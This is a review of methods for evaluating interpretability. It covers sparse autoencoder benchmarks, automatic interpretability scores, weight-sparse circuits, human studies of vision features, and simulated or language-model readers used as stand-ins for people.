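Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues tested autoencoders on artificial activations. They created 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and made each activation by adding about 20 of them. The autoencoders had room for 3,200 features and a target $L_0$ of 20, which matched the data.

When all the true features were equally common, three of the four designs reached an explained variance of about 0.67 but found almost none of them. BatchTopK, one of the three, came close to only 3 of the 3,200. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four designs reached an explained variance of 0.71, and the same three recovered 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them among the most common. With so many directions in so few dimensions, many different combinations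 can add up to nearly the same activations.

The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the features in the first test and 43% in the second. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to its strict limit on the number of active features, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. Sparsity can therefore help an autoencoder find the right features, but this depends heavily on how the design enforces it.

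Autoencoders did better in a different artificial test. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) used 16,384 true features, many of them arranged in hierarchies, and trained autoencoders with room for 4,096. Each learned direction was paired with a true one, and the average similarity was between 0.56 and 0.79 for almost all the autoencoders, where 1 is a perfect match. These autoencoders had to find only a quarter of the features, which may have made the task easier.

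On real models, researchers can at least check whether training twice produces the same features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on between 5 million and 500 million words or parts of words. Reconstruction was already close to its final level with 5 million. But for one design on Google's Gemma 2, only 2% of the features learned from 5 million closely matched those learned from 500 million, compared with 29% of the features learned from 50 million.

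Ghosh and colleagues also report evidence in the autoencoders' favour from Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that features that change from one training run to the next contribute little to reconstruction and lie within small groups of directions that do recur. If so, two autoencoders can capture the same important structure but divide it into different features. This is somewhat reassuring for a researcher who wants to know which region of the activations matters, but less so for one who wants to say that the model has a feature for a particular concept.

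### Automatic interpretability scores

Reconstruction and sparsity say nothing about whether a feature means anything to a reader. To measure this cheaply, researchers ask a language model to describe the feature and test the description:

1. A program collects passages in which the feature fires.
2. A language model reads them and writes a short description, such as "mentions of watermelon".
3. A second language model reads the description and predicts which of a new set of passages activate the feature.

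The score is the share of the new passages that the second model gets right. This is forward simulation of a single feature, with a language model in place of the person.

The choice of test passages affects the score. Zhang and Wang give the example of a feature that fires only on mentions of Socrates and Los Angeles, which make up about one word in 10,000. A small random sample of text would probably contain neither, so the test could not distinguish a good description from a bad one. Researchers therefore usually include passages in which the feature fires.

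In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) asked whether a high score shows that a network has learned something. They trained autoencoders on language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of these models with random weights. In many settings, features from the random networks scored about as well as features from the trained ones. The scores fell to roughly chance only in a control that replaced each word's input with fresh noise every time the word appeared.

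The features differed in ways the scores did not reflect. Features from random networks tended to fire on one or a few specific words at every depth. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. A feature that fires only on "watermelon" deserves a high score for clarity because it is easy to describe, but that score is not evidence of what the network has learned.

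Heap and colleagues acknowledge other points in the method's favour. Text is sparse, since any given concept appears rarely, and a random network may pass this structure on. An autoencoder that finds this structure would then be describing the random network correctly. The gap between trained and random networks was also wider for small models. Earlier work on chess found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

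Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead of the language model. They fixed either the encoder's or the decoder's directions at random values and trained the rest. In a third version, the decoder's directions could move only a limited distance from their random starting points.

| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (explained variance) | 0.85 | 0.79 |
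| Automatic interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without affecting others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The differences are small, but each partly random autoencoder still learned a large part of its solution. In the version with limited movement, a direction had to keep a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point, but it could still reach a similarity of 0.6 to a real feature. The results show that these measures respond weakly to large restrictions on what an autoencoder can learn, not that random features are as good as learned ones.

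### Clear descriptions that miss part of the feature

A clear description of a feature can also omit the cases where the feature fails to fire. Tian and colleagues asked a language model to write new passages similar to those that activated a feature, then checked whether the feature fired on them. Of 1,347 features with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer.

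People confirmed that the passages were fair tests by comparing each one with real examples for the same feature, without knowing where the passage came from. They judged 79% of the new passages that failed to activate the feature to be indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate it. Someone who trusted the description would therefore expect the feature to activate when it doesn't. The problem affected only 6% of the high-scoring features, though, and the researchers had left out rare features and those that depended on a long context. Autoencoders with more features did worse on average.

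Zhang and Wang object to averaging interpretability scores over all features equally. In hundreds of autoencoders, they found that the features contributing most to the activations were harder to interpret than the rest and more likely to duplicate one another. The ten features that fired most often supplied a median of 7.8% of the total strength, and more than 30% in some autoencoders. If those ten were unintelligible and 9,990 others were clear, the average score would still be almost perfect.

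They also found that sparser autoencoders tended to concentrate more strength in their dominant features. In the small language model GPT-2, this held for 17 of 18 combinations of design and size. A lower $L_0$ may therefore come from switching off minor features rather than separating concepts more cleanly.

Zhang and Wang propose giving more weight to dominant features. This makes sense for explaining the model's activations, but strength is an imperfect guide to importance because, as they acknowledge, a feature's effect on the output also depends on whether later layers use it. Even by their measure, the ten most frequent features account for less than 10% of the total strength in a typical autoencoder.

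### Noisy benchmarks

Developers often present a new kind of autoencoder as better because it scores slightly higher than the last. Chanin examined whether the measures in SAEBench, the standard set of tests, can support such claims. The checks included scoring the same autoencoder five times with different random seeds and comparing scores with true quality on the artificial data.

Besides automatic interpretability, the table covers three measures. Sparse probing tests how well a few features can detect a known concept, such as a person's profession. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes features linked to one concept and checks that other concepts remain. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) tests whether removing features can break an unwanted association, such as one between being a doctor and being male. The second column shows how far apart two scores must be for a single run of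 each to be enough to distinguish them.

| Measure | Smallest reliable difference | Correlation with true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic interpretability | 0.016 | not testable |
| Sparse probing, 1 feature | 0.035 | 0.48 to 0.70 |
| TPP, 500 features | 0.039 | 0.60 |
| SCR, 10 features | 0.031 | 0.65 |
| SCR, 500 features | 0.086 | −0.64 |

With 500 features, SCR gave lower scores to better autoencoders, and both SCR and TPP got worse during training. With 10 features, SCR's usual setting, SCR ranked a perfect solution below 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders, and TPP had almost no correlation with true quality (−0.03). Chanin recommends abandoning both measures.

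The automatic interpretability score was fairly repeatable, but Chanin could not check its accuracy because the artificial features have no meaning in words. It also failed to distinguish four versions of one design once Chanin allowed for random variation in training. Only seven of 34 scores could distinguish them with confidence, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. Reconstruction is therefore the more precise proxy, although Korznikov and colleagues' experiment shows that it can precisely measure the wrong thing.

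Chanin thinks the problem can be solved. The most reliable measure was a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five, which suggests that larger and more varied tests would make the other measures more reliable too.

### Clear features and useful features

Researchers can use features to steer a model, adding a feature's direction to the activations to change what the model writes. Strengthening a feature for cake, for example, should make the model talk about cake. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether autoencoders with clearer features are better for steering. They trained 90 autoencoders on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. A language model rated the steered text on whether it expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently.

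The autoencoders' interpretability and steering scores had a Kendall's tau of 0.30 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42), so when two autoencoders differ on both scores, the one with more interpretable features also steers better about 65% of the time. The correlation was strongest (0.54) among the sparsest autoencoders, which had about 50 active features, and there was no reliable correlation among those with 160 or more.

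Wang and colleagues then selected the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next word. This improved steering by 53% compared with the best earlier selection method, but steering performance was no longer linked to interpretability. They conclude that interpretability is a poor stand-in for usefulness. A defender could reply that interpretability was never meant to predict steering, since a description of when a feature fires doesn't cover what happens when someone forces it to fire. Steering is also only one use of features, and an auditor looking for a hidden bias may benefit from a clear feature even if strengthening it has little effect.

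### Circuit size in weight-sparse networks

Sparse autoencoders search for simple parts in a network's activity without changing the network. Researchers at OpenAI instead trained small language models to be simple from the start (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*). They forced most of the weights to be zero, leaving about one in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models, so each neuron had only a few connections for a researcher to trace.

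They measured interpretability by circuit size. A circuit is the part of a network that performs a particular task, and its size is the number of non-zero weights, or connections. For the lender's rule, a network with two hidden units needs six connections, two into each unit and one out of it. The circuit for approving people with a steady income and low debt uses three of them.

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks about Python code, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, a program searched for the smallest circuit that performed well enough with every other part of the network fixed at its average activity. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks with similar overall performance. Deleting a circuit and keeping the rest of the network severely damaged performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary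 as well as sufficient.

The researchers call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability". They spent about a day on each of three circuits to see whether they could understand them. The circuit for quotation marks had nine connections. One neuron detected an opening quotation mark, another recorded which type it was, and a later part of the network copied that type to the end of the string.

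A second circuit computed how deeply lists were nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the whole text. Gao and colleagues inferred that a very long list would dilute the average and make the network close the list wrongly. Very long lists did cause this error, both in that network and in ordinary networks of similar ability. Correctly predicting an unexpected failure is much better evidence of understanding than a circuit's small size, although the experts who made this prediction had built the network.

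The simplified diagram of the bracket circuit has only four connections, but the parts it describes have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the parts it omits have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could have found this circuit without already knowing the task. They also chose the three circuits for their apparent simplicity.

Later work supports the idea that sparse weights are easier to interpret. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the non-zero weights in such networks can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary networks. The main obstacle is that weight-sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of similar ability, so Gao and colleagues do not expect them to match leading models. The team has begun to train sparse networks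 alongside ordinary ones, with connections that translate between the two, so that a finding in one can be tested in the other.

### Testing internal features on people

*Understanding AI from the Inside* proposes measuring an explanation's value directly, by how much more accurately people predict a model's behavior with it than without it. The largest experiments with internal features have used images and tested whether people can predict the behavior of a single unit rather than a whole model.

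In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) collected more than 130,000 answers about 767 units (neurons or similar components) in nine image networks. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. They chose correctly about 80% of the time, and units in larger or more accurate networks were no easier to predict. Participants did much worse when the new images activated the unit less extremely. Simple statistics, including how sparsely a unit fired, did not predict how well people did.

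These answers made it possible to check an automatic score against people. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participant with a program that rates how similar two images look. For a new image $q$, let $\Delta(q)$ be its average similarity to the strongly activating examples minus its average similarity to the weakly activating ones. The estimated probability of choosing correctly is

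$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(\Delta(q^+)-\Delta(q^-))}}$$

where $q^+$ is the image that really activates the unit more, $q^-$ is the other image and $\alpha$ is a constant. A unit's score is the average of $p$ over 20 pairs of images.

The score correlated at 0.80 with people's accuracy on individual units, close to the maximum of about 0.82 that random variation in the human answers allowed. For averages over whole networks, the correlation was 0.98. Zimmermann and colleagues then used the score to pick the easiest and hardest units in two networks and tested 236 new people on them. The predictions correlated at 0.85 with the results. This is some of the best evidence that an automatic score can predict human performance. The score works by imitating the task that people did, whereas $L_0$ and explained variance only describe the network.

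An automatic score that imitates a human task also has that task's weaknesses. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated the choice between two images but replaced the strongly activating examples with ones that revealed almost nothing about the unit. People should have been right half the time, but they were right 60% of the time for one network and 54% for another, apparently because they ruled out the image that resembled the weakly activating examples. The first network had seemed easier to interpret in the 2023 data, but the second seemed easier when Colin and colleagues measured each from its own baseline. The automatic score uses the same weakly activating examples, so it may reward the same shortcut.

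Colin and colleagues therefore designed two tasks that were not multiple-choice. Participants studied images that activated a feature, with heatmaps showing where it fired. They then either clicked where they expected it to fire in a new image or described it in their own words. The features came from sparse autoencoders trained on six image models, and the analysis covers about 13,400 answers from 377 people. The first two models in the table learned from labelled images, while the other four are more recent general-purpose models. A click score of 50 is chance level. Agreement measures how similar different people's descriptions were.

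| Model | Click score | Agreement | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four newer models had less interpretable features than ViT-B, a model of similar size. People were most confident about DINOv2 but did worst on it in both columns. As in Baer and colleagues' experiment with curves, confidence was a poor indicator of understanding.

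Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between interpretability and performance across six models. They conclude that the two are unrelated, but six models are too few to establish that. The estimated correlations with performance at classifying images and dividing them into regions were all negative (−0.48 to −0.77), which is compatible with the decline that Zimmermann and colleagues found across 835 models.

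One of the two properties that did predict how well people understood the features was whether a model groups broad categories as people do, for example by treating a buffalo as more like a spider than like grass. On one of two datasets, this agreement correlated at about 0.85 with each measure of understanding. Agreement with people about finer distinctions, such as those between species of butterfly, did not predict understanding.

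The other property was locality, or how tightly a feature's activity is concentrated in one part of an image. Colin and colleagues measured it with a formula for sparsity:

$$H(x)=\frac{\sqrt{n}-\|x\|_1/\|x\|_2}{\sqrt{n}-1}$$

Here $x$ lists the heatmap's values at its $n$ pixels. $H$ is 0 when activity is spread evenly and 1 when it is all on one pixel. Locality correlated at 0.91 with people's click scores and at 0.82 with their agreement. A feature that fires on a wheel is easier for people to point to and name than one that fires across half the street.

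Sparsity within an image therefore seems to help people, but it differs from $L_0$, the number of features that fire. All six autoencoders had the same limit on active features, so the experiment could not test whether a lower limit would help. The method may also partly produce the link with click scores, because the researchers used the same kind of heatmap to measure locality, explain the features and score the clicks. The result for agreement between descriptions is more convincing because it doesn't depend on the scoring, but it needs repeating because the researchers tested many properties on six models.

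## Simulated readers in place of size counts

Counting the rules or features in an explanation measures its size but not what a reader can do with it. Researchers can instead imitate the reader's task, as Zimmermann and colleagues did for units in image networks. For explanations of whole models, researchers build a program that uses an explanation to attempt the task a person would face, and they prefer explanations that lead to more correct answers. These programs include ordinary learning algorithms, models of human memory and effort, and language models.

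### Training an algorithm on explanations

*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) turns planned experiments into training data for a learning algorithm. Each example contains what a participant would see, such as a loan applicant's details and an attribution, and the right answer to the question the participant would be asked. The algorithm trains on some examples and then answers new ones, and its accuracy on the new ones is the explanation's score. The researcher repeats this for each kind of explanation to decide which ones to test on people.

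Chen and colleagues compared the program with people on three tasks. The first was forward simulation, with human results from Hase and Bansal's 2020 experiment. In the second, participants said whether raising one feature would raise the model's output. In the third, they judged whether a model's training data had a fault, in which some high earners' real ages had been replaced with the average age. Chen and colleagues recruited 80 people for each of the second and third tasks, 20 per type of explanation. The explanations included LIME, SHAP, Anchors, which gives a rule that is enough to fix the prediction, and GAM, which adds up one curve per feature.

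| Task | Explanation | Program's accuracy | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | LIME | 94.2% | 81.9% |
| | Anchors | 89.2% | 75.8% |
| | None | 82.3% | 70.7% |
| Say whether the output rises | LIME | 94.5% | 69.4% |
| | SHAP | 52.5% | 41.4% |
| | GAM | 53.5% | 45.7% |
| | None | 55.6% | 48.6% |
| Detect the fault | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
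| | Predictions only | 67.3% | 40.7% |

The program trained on 16 examples for the first two tasks. For the third, each example contained 1,000 records. On all three tasks, the explanations that helped the program most also helped people most. But the program was right 94% to 100% of the time with the best explanations, while people were right 64% to 82% of the time. Chen and colleagues therefore advise against using the program's accuracy to predict human accuracy, or relying on small differences between explanations.

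The agreement on forward simulation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the program received an explanation for every case it had to predict, whereas Hase and Bansal explained one set of cases and tested people on another. The program may also have learned to add up LIME's scores, which largely reveals the answer.

A program that trains on correct answers can also make up for a bad explanation. The invented lender has only 16 kinds of applicant, so a program with enough examples could learn every decision from the four facts alone. It would then score 100% with any explanation, including a false one. People may instead believe a misleading explanation. Those who saw SHAP scores in the second task did slightly worse than guessing, perhaps because a positive score seems to mean that raising the feature will raise the output, which isn't always true.

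### Simulating properties instead of methods

A simulation in which LIME beats SHAP doesn't show which of LIME's properties made the difference. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Nofshin, Brown and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares properties directly. Its system, XAIsim2real, takes a model, a task and a property such as sparsity. It searches for the most faithful attribution that has the property, trains a simulated user on the task, and outputs that user's accuracy.

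One of the properties was robustness, which means that similar inputs get similar explanations. If $w$ and $w'$ are the attributions for inputs $x$ and $x'$, the measure is

$$\max_{\|x-x'\|\le r}\frac{\|w-w'\|}{\|x-x'\|}$$

where $r$ is how far apart two inputs can be and still count as similar. Lower values mean a more robust explanation.

The simulated user is a decision tree with at most two levels of questions. It learns from ten examples, and every number it receives is rounded to one significant figure. A second version imitates someone in a hurry by adding up only the two largest contributions to a prediction.

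The simulation predicted that the most faithful attributions would be best for detecting whether a model had used a forbidden feature, and that robust ones would be best for judging whether a changed input would raise or lower the output. It also predicted that faithful and sparse attributions would do equally well in forward simulation, but that sparse ones would do better under time pressure. Nofshin and colleagues tested these predictions on 156 people who had passed comprehension checks, using invented medical cases about aliens. Each combination of task and explanation usually had about ten people.

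The researchers measured people's accuracy on the tasks, not their preferences, although they write that XAIsim2real "accurately predicts user preferences across three tasks". Of 17 differences that the simulation predicted, seven were statistically significant among all participants and 13 among the better-scoring half of each group. No significant difference went the opposite way. The result for the better-scoring half is weaker evidence than it seems, because keeping only high scorers shrinks the spread within each group, which makes chance differences look more significant. The researchers had also picked many of the test questions because the simulated user got them right only with the explanation that the simulation predicted would work better.

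The predictions held best for the forbidden feature, where all three predicted differences appeared among participants as a whole. Under time pressure, none of the five predicted differences appeared in the whole group. Sparse attributions had an advantage only among the better-performing half of participants, so the study gives limited support to what Lage and colleagues expected, that complexity matters more when people are rushed.

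The simulation could also rank explanations correctly without showing why people did better with some than others. Robust attributions hardly changed between aliens, and some participants did well by ignoring them and working out the pattern from the practice cases. The top-ranked explanation may therefore have helped partly because it was easy to ignore. On the forbidden-feature task, people did better than the simulated user because they checked whether the feature's score was exactly zero, while the simulated user's decision tree used a looser cut-off.

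### Seven ways of using rules and weights

Rawshan and colleagues wanted a simulated reader with human limits, such as forgetting examples and tiring of arithmetic, which a decision tree trained on ten examples lacks. They began by asking 24 students to think aloud while using two kinds of explanation for a neural network. The "rules" explanation was a small decision tree. The "weights" explanation was a list of numbers to multiply by an item's attributes and add up, with the sign of the total giving the answer. The students predicted the network's output and also changed one attribute to flip that output, sometimes with the explanation hidden.

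| Task | Explanation | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Predict | Weights | Multiplied and added roughly, often using only the largest terms |
| Predict | Weights | Judged by impression, from which attributes looked high and which way they pushed |
| Predict | Rules | Followed the tree from the top, comparing each attribute with its threshold |
| Flip | Weights | Worked out how far the total was from zero and divided by one weight |
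| Flip | Weights | Moved an influential attribute until the change felt large enough |
| Flip | Rules | Moved an attribute across a threshold in the tree |
| Flip | Either | Repeated a change they had made before |

One student divided a total of 290 by 90, the weight for a mushroom's height, and concluded that the height had to fall by a little over 3. Nobody managed this calculation when the weights were hidden.

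### How CoXAM chooses a strategy

Rawshan and colleagues built these strategies into CoXAM, short for Cognitive XAI-Adaptive Model. CoXAM stores each weight, threshold and branch as a separate memory. A memory's strength is

$$A=\ln\Bigl(\sum_{j}\Delta t_j^{-0.5}\Bigr)-m+\varepsilon$$

where $\Delta t_j$ is the time since its $j$th use, $m$ is the number of ways it fails to match what the reader is trying to recall, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. CoXAM recalls the memory only if its strength exceeds a threshold. Leaving out noise and mismatches, a weight used 4 and 16 seconds ago has a strength of $\ln(0.5+0.25)=-0.29$. One used only once, 100 seconds ago, has a strength of $-2.30$. With a threshold of −1, CoXAM would recall the first and forget the second. Recalling a tree takes a chain of such memories, so a single failure can end the attempt.

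CoXAM then estimates how clearly the evidence points to one answer. For weights $w_r$ and attribute values $x_r$, the clarity is

$$e=\frac{\bigl|\sum_r w_r x_r\bigr|}{\sum_r |w_r x_r|}$$

Suppose an applicant's steady income adds 3 points, low debt adds 2 and the lack of a home subtracts 4. The total is 1 and the clarity is 1/9, or 0.11. If the lack of a home subtracted only 1 point, the clarity would be 4/6, or 0.67. The probability that the simulated reader gives the answer to which the total points is

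$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2ae/\nu^2}}$$

where the base of the power is the usual constant 2.718, $a$ is effort and $\nu$ is mental noise. With both set to 1, this probability is 56% in the first case and 79% in the second. CoXAM also answers at random 5% of the time, to allow for slips.

To choose a strategy $s$, CoXAM weighs its chance of success $U$ against the time $T$ it takes:

$$V(s)=U(s)-\gamma\,T(s)$$

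where $\gamma$ is the cost of a second. It allows one second for each item read and two for each mental calculation. This resembles the operation count of Slack and colleagues, but it includes only the steps that the reader takes with a given strategy. Suppose careful arithmetic is right 80% of the time and takes 10 seconds, while a quick impression is right 70% of the time and takes 4. At a cost of 0.01 per second, arithmetic has the higher value (0.70 against 0.66). At 0.03, the impression does (0.58 against 0.50).

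CoXAM doesn't have these values before it starts a new task, so a small neural network learns by trial and error which strategy to use, how much effort to use and which attributes to consider. Rawshan and colleagues first trained the network on four other datasets, to stand in for a person's past experience.

### Rules against weights

Their main experiment used two networks, one that rated wines and one that sorted mushrooms into edible and poisonous. Each of the 340 participants made 40 predictions and tried 40 times to flip an output. (The researchers report 27,600 trials, but these numbers multiply to 27,200.) Some people saw rules, some saw weights, and some saw either one at random on each trial. Both kinds of explanation agreed with the network in 90% of cases, so differences in fidelity can't explain the results.

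| Task | Rules | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms: predict with the explanation visible | 78.7% | 65.6% |
| Wine: predict with the explanation hidden | 63.9% | 72.3% |
| Wine: flip the output | 26.8% | 43.6% |

Rules worked better for mushrooms and weights worked better for wine, but not on every task. The researchers found no clear advantage for weights on wine predictions while the explanation was on the screen, and no significant difference on flipping the model's output for mushrooms. They suggest that weights suited the wine data because its attributes relate more linearly to quality. The mushroom tree also had two fewer leaves than the wine tree, and an experiment with only two datasets can't separate these possible causes.

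Rules were much harder to use from memory than when they were visible. When Rawshan and colleagues hid them, accuracy fell from 78.7% to 63.9% for mushrooms and from 74.8% to 63.9% for wine. Hiding the weights made no significant difference. A developer who only compared the explanations while they were visible, or only counted their parts, would miss this. The trees had a depth of two or three, and the other explanations had between three and six weights, but size had no significant effect.

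CoXAM may explain these results. It classified 73% of the wines correctly when it judged by impression, compared with 48% when it did the arithmetic. For mushrooms, arithmetic did better, at 63% against 53%, apparently because the numbers were easier to handle. Forgetting also affected the impressions less than the tree. These figures describe the simulation, though, and the researchers did not observe which strategy each of the 340 people used.

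### How closely CoXAM fits people

Rawshan and colleagues compared CoXAM with simpler simulated readers. One gave the answer that the explanation implied, with some random errors. Another copied the answers to the most similar earlier cases. The table shows the typical probability, calculated from the published likelihoods, that each gave to the answer a participant chose. Guessing would give 50%.

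| Simulated reader | Wine, rules | Wine, weights | Mushrooms, rules | Mushrooms, weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoXAM | 62% | 61% | 60% | 58% |
| The explanation's own answer | 51% | 50% | 58% | 40% |
| Most similar earlier cases | 48% | 47% | 55% | 50% |

CoXAM fitted best in every column, but the stand-ins it was compared with were weak. A well-tuned stand-in that mixes in random errors should never do worse than guessing, yet one scored 40%. For mushroom rules, where the stand-in did well, it had a better score than CoXAM on BIC, which penalises a model for each setting the researcher has to fit.

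On the flipping task, CoXAM gave a typical probability of 27% to 41% to the attribute that people chose, compared with 17% for a random pick from six. A stand-in that favoured the attributes with the highest SHAP scores reached 24% to 35%. The published BIC scores for this task leave out the penalty for CoXAM's three fitted settings. Adding it makes CoXAM and the stand-in roughly equal in five of the six conditions.

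CoXAM reproduced the average accuracy of groups much better than individual answers. Across 12 combinations of dataset, explanation and visibility, its accuracy in forward simulation correlated at 0.91 with people's, with a typical error of 1.8 percentage points. For flipping, the correlation was 0.72 and the typical error was 5.5 points. But Rawshan and colleagues had tuned CoXAM to each participant's answers, so the results show how well it fits those participants but not whether it can predict new ones. Zimmermann and colleagues, by contrast, checked their score for image units on new participants.

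A developer with a new explanation would have no such answers to tune CoXAM on and would have to reuse settings fitted to earlier participants. CoXAM also covers only decision trees and linear weights, with six attributes and two possible outputs. To extend it to another kind of explanation, researchers would again have to watch people to find the strategies they use. Rawshan and colleagues recommend using CoXAM to form hypotheses before an experiment, not to replace the experiment.

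### Language models as participants and judges

A language model can attempt almost any task a researcher can describe, without new training. In an early test, *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) found that seven language models reproduced most conclusions of one experiment on counterfactual and causal explanations. *ConSim* (2025) scores concept-based explanations by how well language models can use them to predict a classifier's outputs, on a scale impractical with people. In practice, language models often act as judges instead. For *ExCritique*, Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026) interviewed nine researchers and practitioners. The five from large technology companies said they almost always used automated judges by default to evaluate open-ended text. Interviewees also found the resulting scores hard to interpret and verify.

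In *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 38 people and two language models to assign irises to one of two species from four measurements. The people and the models had the same three conditions: a LIME explanation, similar training examples or no explanation. Each language model answered 38 times to match the number of people.

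People's accuracy depended on whether they had an explanation, but GPT-4o's did not. GPT-4o could probably classify the flowers from the measurements and the species averages in its instructions, so its accuracy did not show which explanation was useful. It still rated LIME and the similar examples differently on all five questions, including understandability and trust. People's ratings of the two did not differ significantly on any question, so a developer who relied on GPT-4o's ratings would have chosen one over the other without support from people's ratings.

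Unlike people, GPT-4o also gave nearly the same ratings in all 38 of its answers. The F statistic, which compares the differences between explanations with the variation among ratings of the same explanation, was therefore above 5,000 for GPT-4o, compared with between 22 and 29 for people. Asking GPT-4o more times makes its average rating more precise but does not add readers with different abilities.

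In the broadest comparison, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, gave 14 language models adapted versions of five human experiments to test whether the models ranked the explanations in the same order as people had. A rank correlation of 1 means the order is the same, and −1 means it is reversed.

| Experiment | Explanations compared | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
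| Learning a rule and applying it to new cases | 3 | 0.71 |
| Predicting income with an AI's advice | 3 | 0.67 |
| Deciding whether to see a recommended film | 6 | 0.76 |
| Improving a diabetes classifier | 3 | 0.57 |
| Deciding whether to follow advice on getting a loan | not comparable | 0.51 |

The overall average was 0.65, which is better than chance, but with three explanations, a random order has a correlation of at least 0.5 half the time. The loan figure measures how much less willing the language models were to follow advice that required larger changes, not how well they agreed with people. People showed the same tendency only moderately, so a very high figure could mean that a model was less like them.

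More capable models were not reliably better stand-ins for human readers. GPT-5 mini had the highest overall average (0.88), ahead of the newer GPT-5.5 (0.71). On the diabetes task, two recent Claude models scored −0.5, while an older one matched the human order exactly. The uncertainty for single models was large, so these comparisons give more reason to avoid relying on any one model than to choose a particular one.

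Kenny and colleagues explain why a language model may rank explanations correctly even when its accuracy is far from human. Let $\mu_i$ be people's average result with explanation $i$, and $\epsilon_i$ the amount by which the language model's result differs from it. If people do better with explanation $i$ than with $j$, the language model is certain to give the same order when

$$|\epsilon_i-\epsilon_j|<\mu_i-\mu_j$$

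In the original version of the first experiment, people were right 63.6% of the time with counterfactual explanations and 59.0% with none, a gap of 4.6 points. A language model that scored 30 points above people with the explanations and 32 points above them without would still do better with the explanations, but if its advantage without them were 36 points, it would do better without them. The researchers found some support for this account across 26 pairs of conditions. When the gap between people's results was larger, more of the 14 models tended to reproduce its direction (correlation 0.54).

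Language models are therefore most dependable where people's results differ clearly, such as between having a useful explanation and having none. They are less dependable for choosing between two similar methods, which developers often have to do. The task must also be hard for the models. Kenny and colleagues left a second advice-taking study, on guessing professions from biographies, out of their main results because the models did so well unaided that explanations could add little. They recommend checking results across several models and prompt wordings, and testing the most promising explanations on people.
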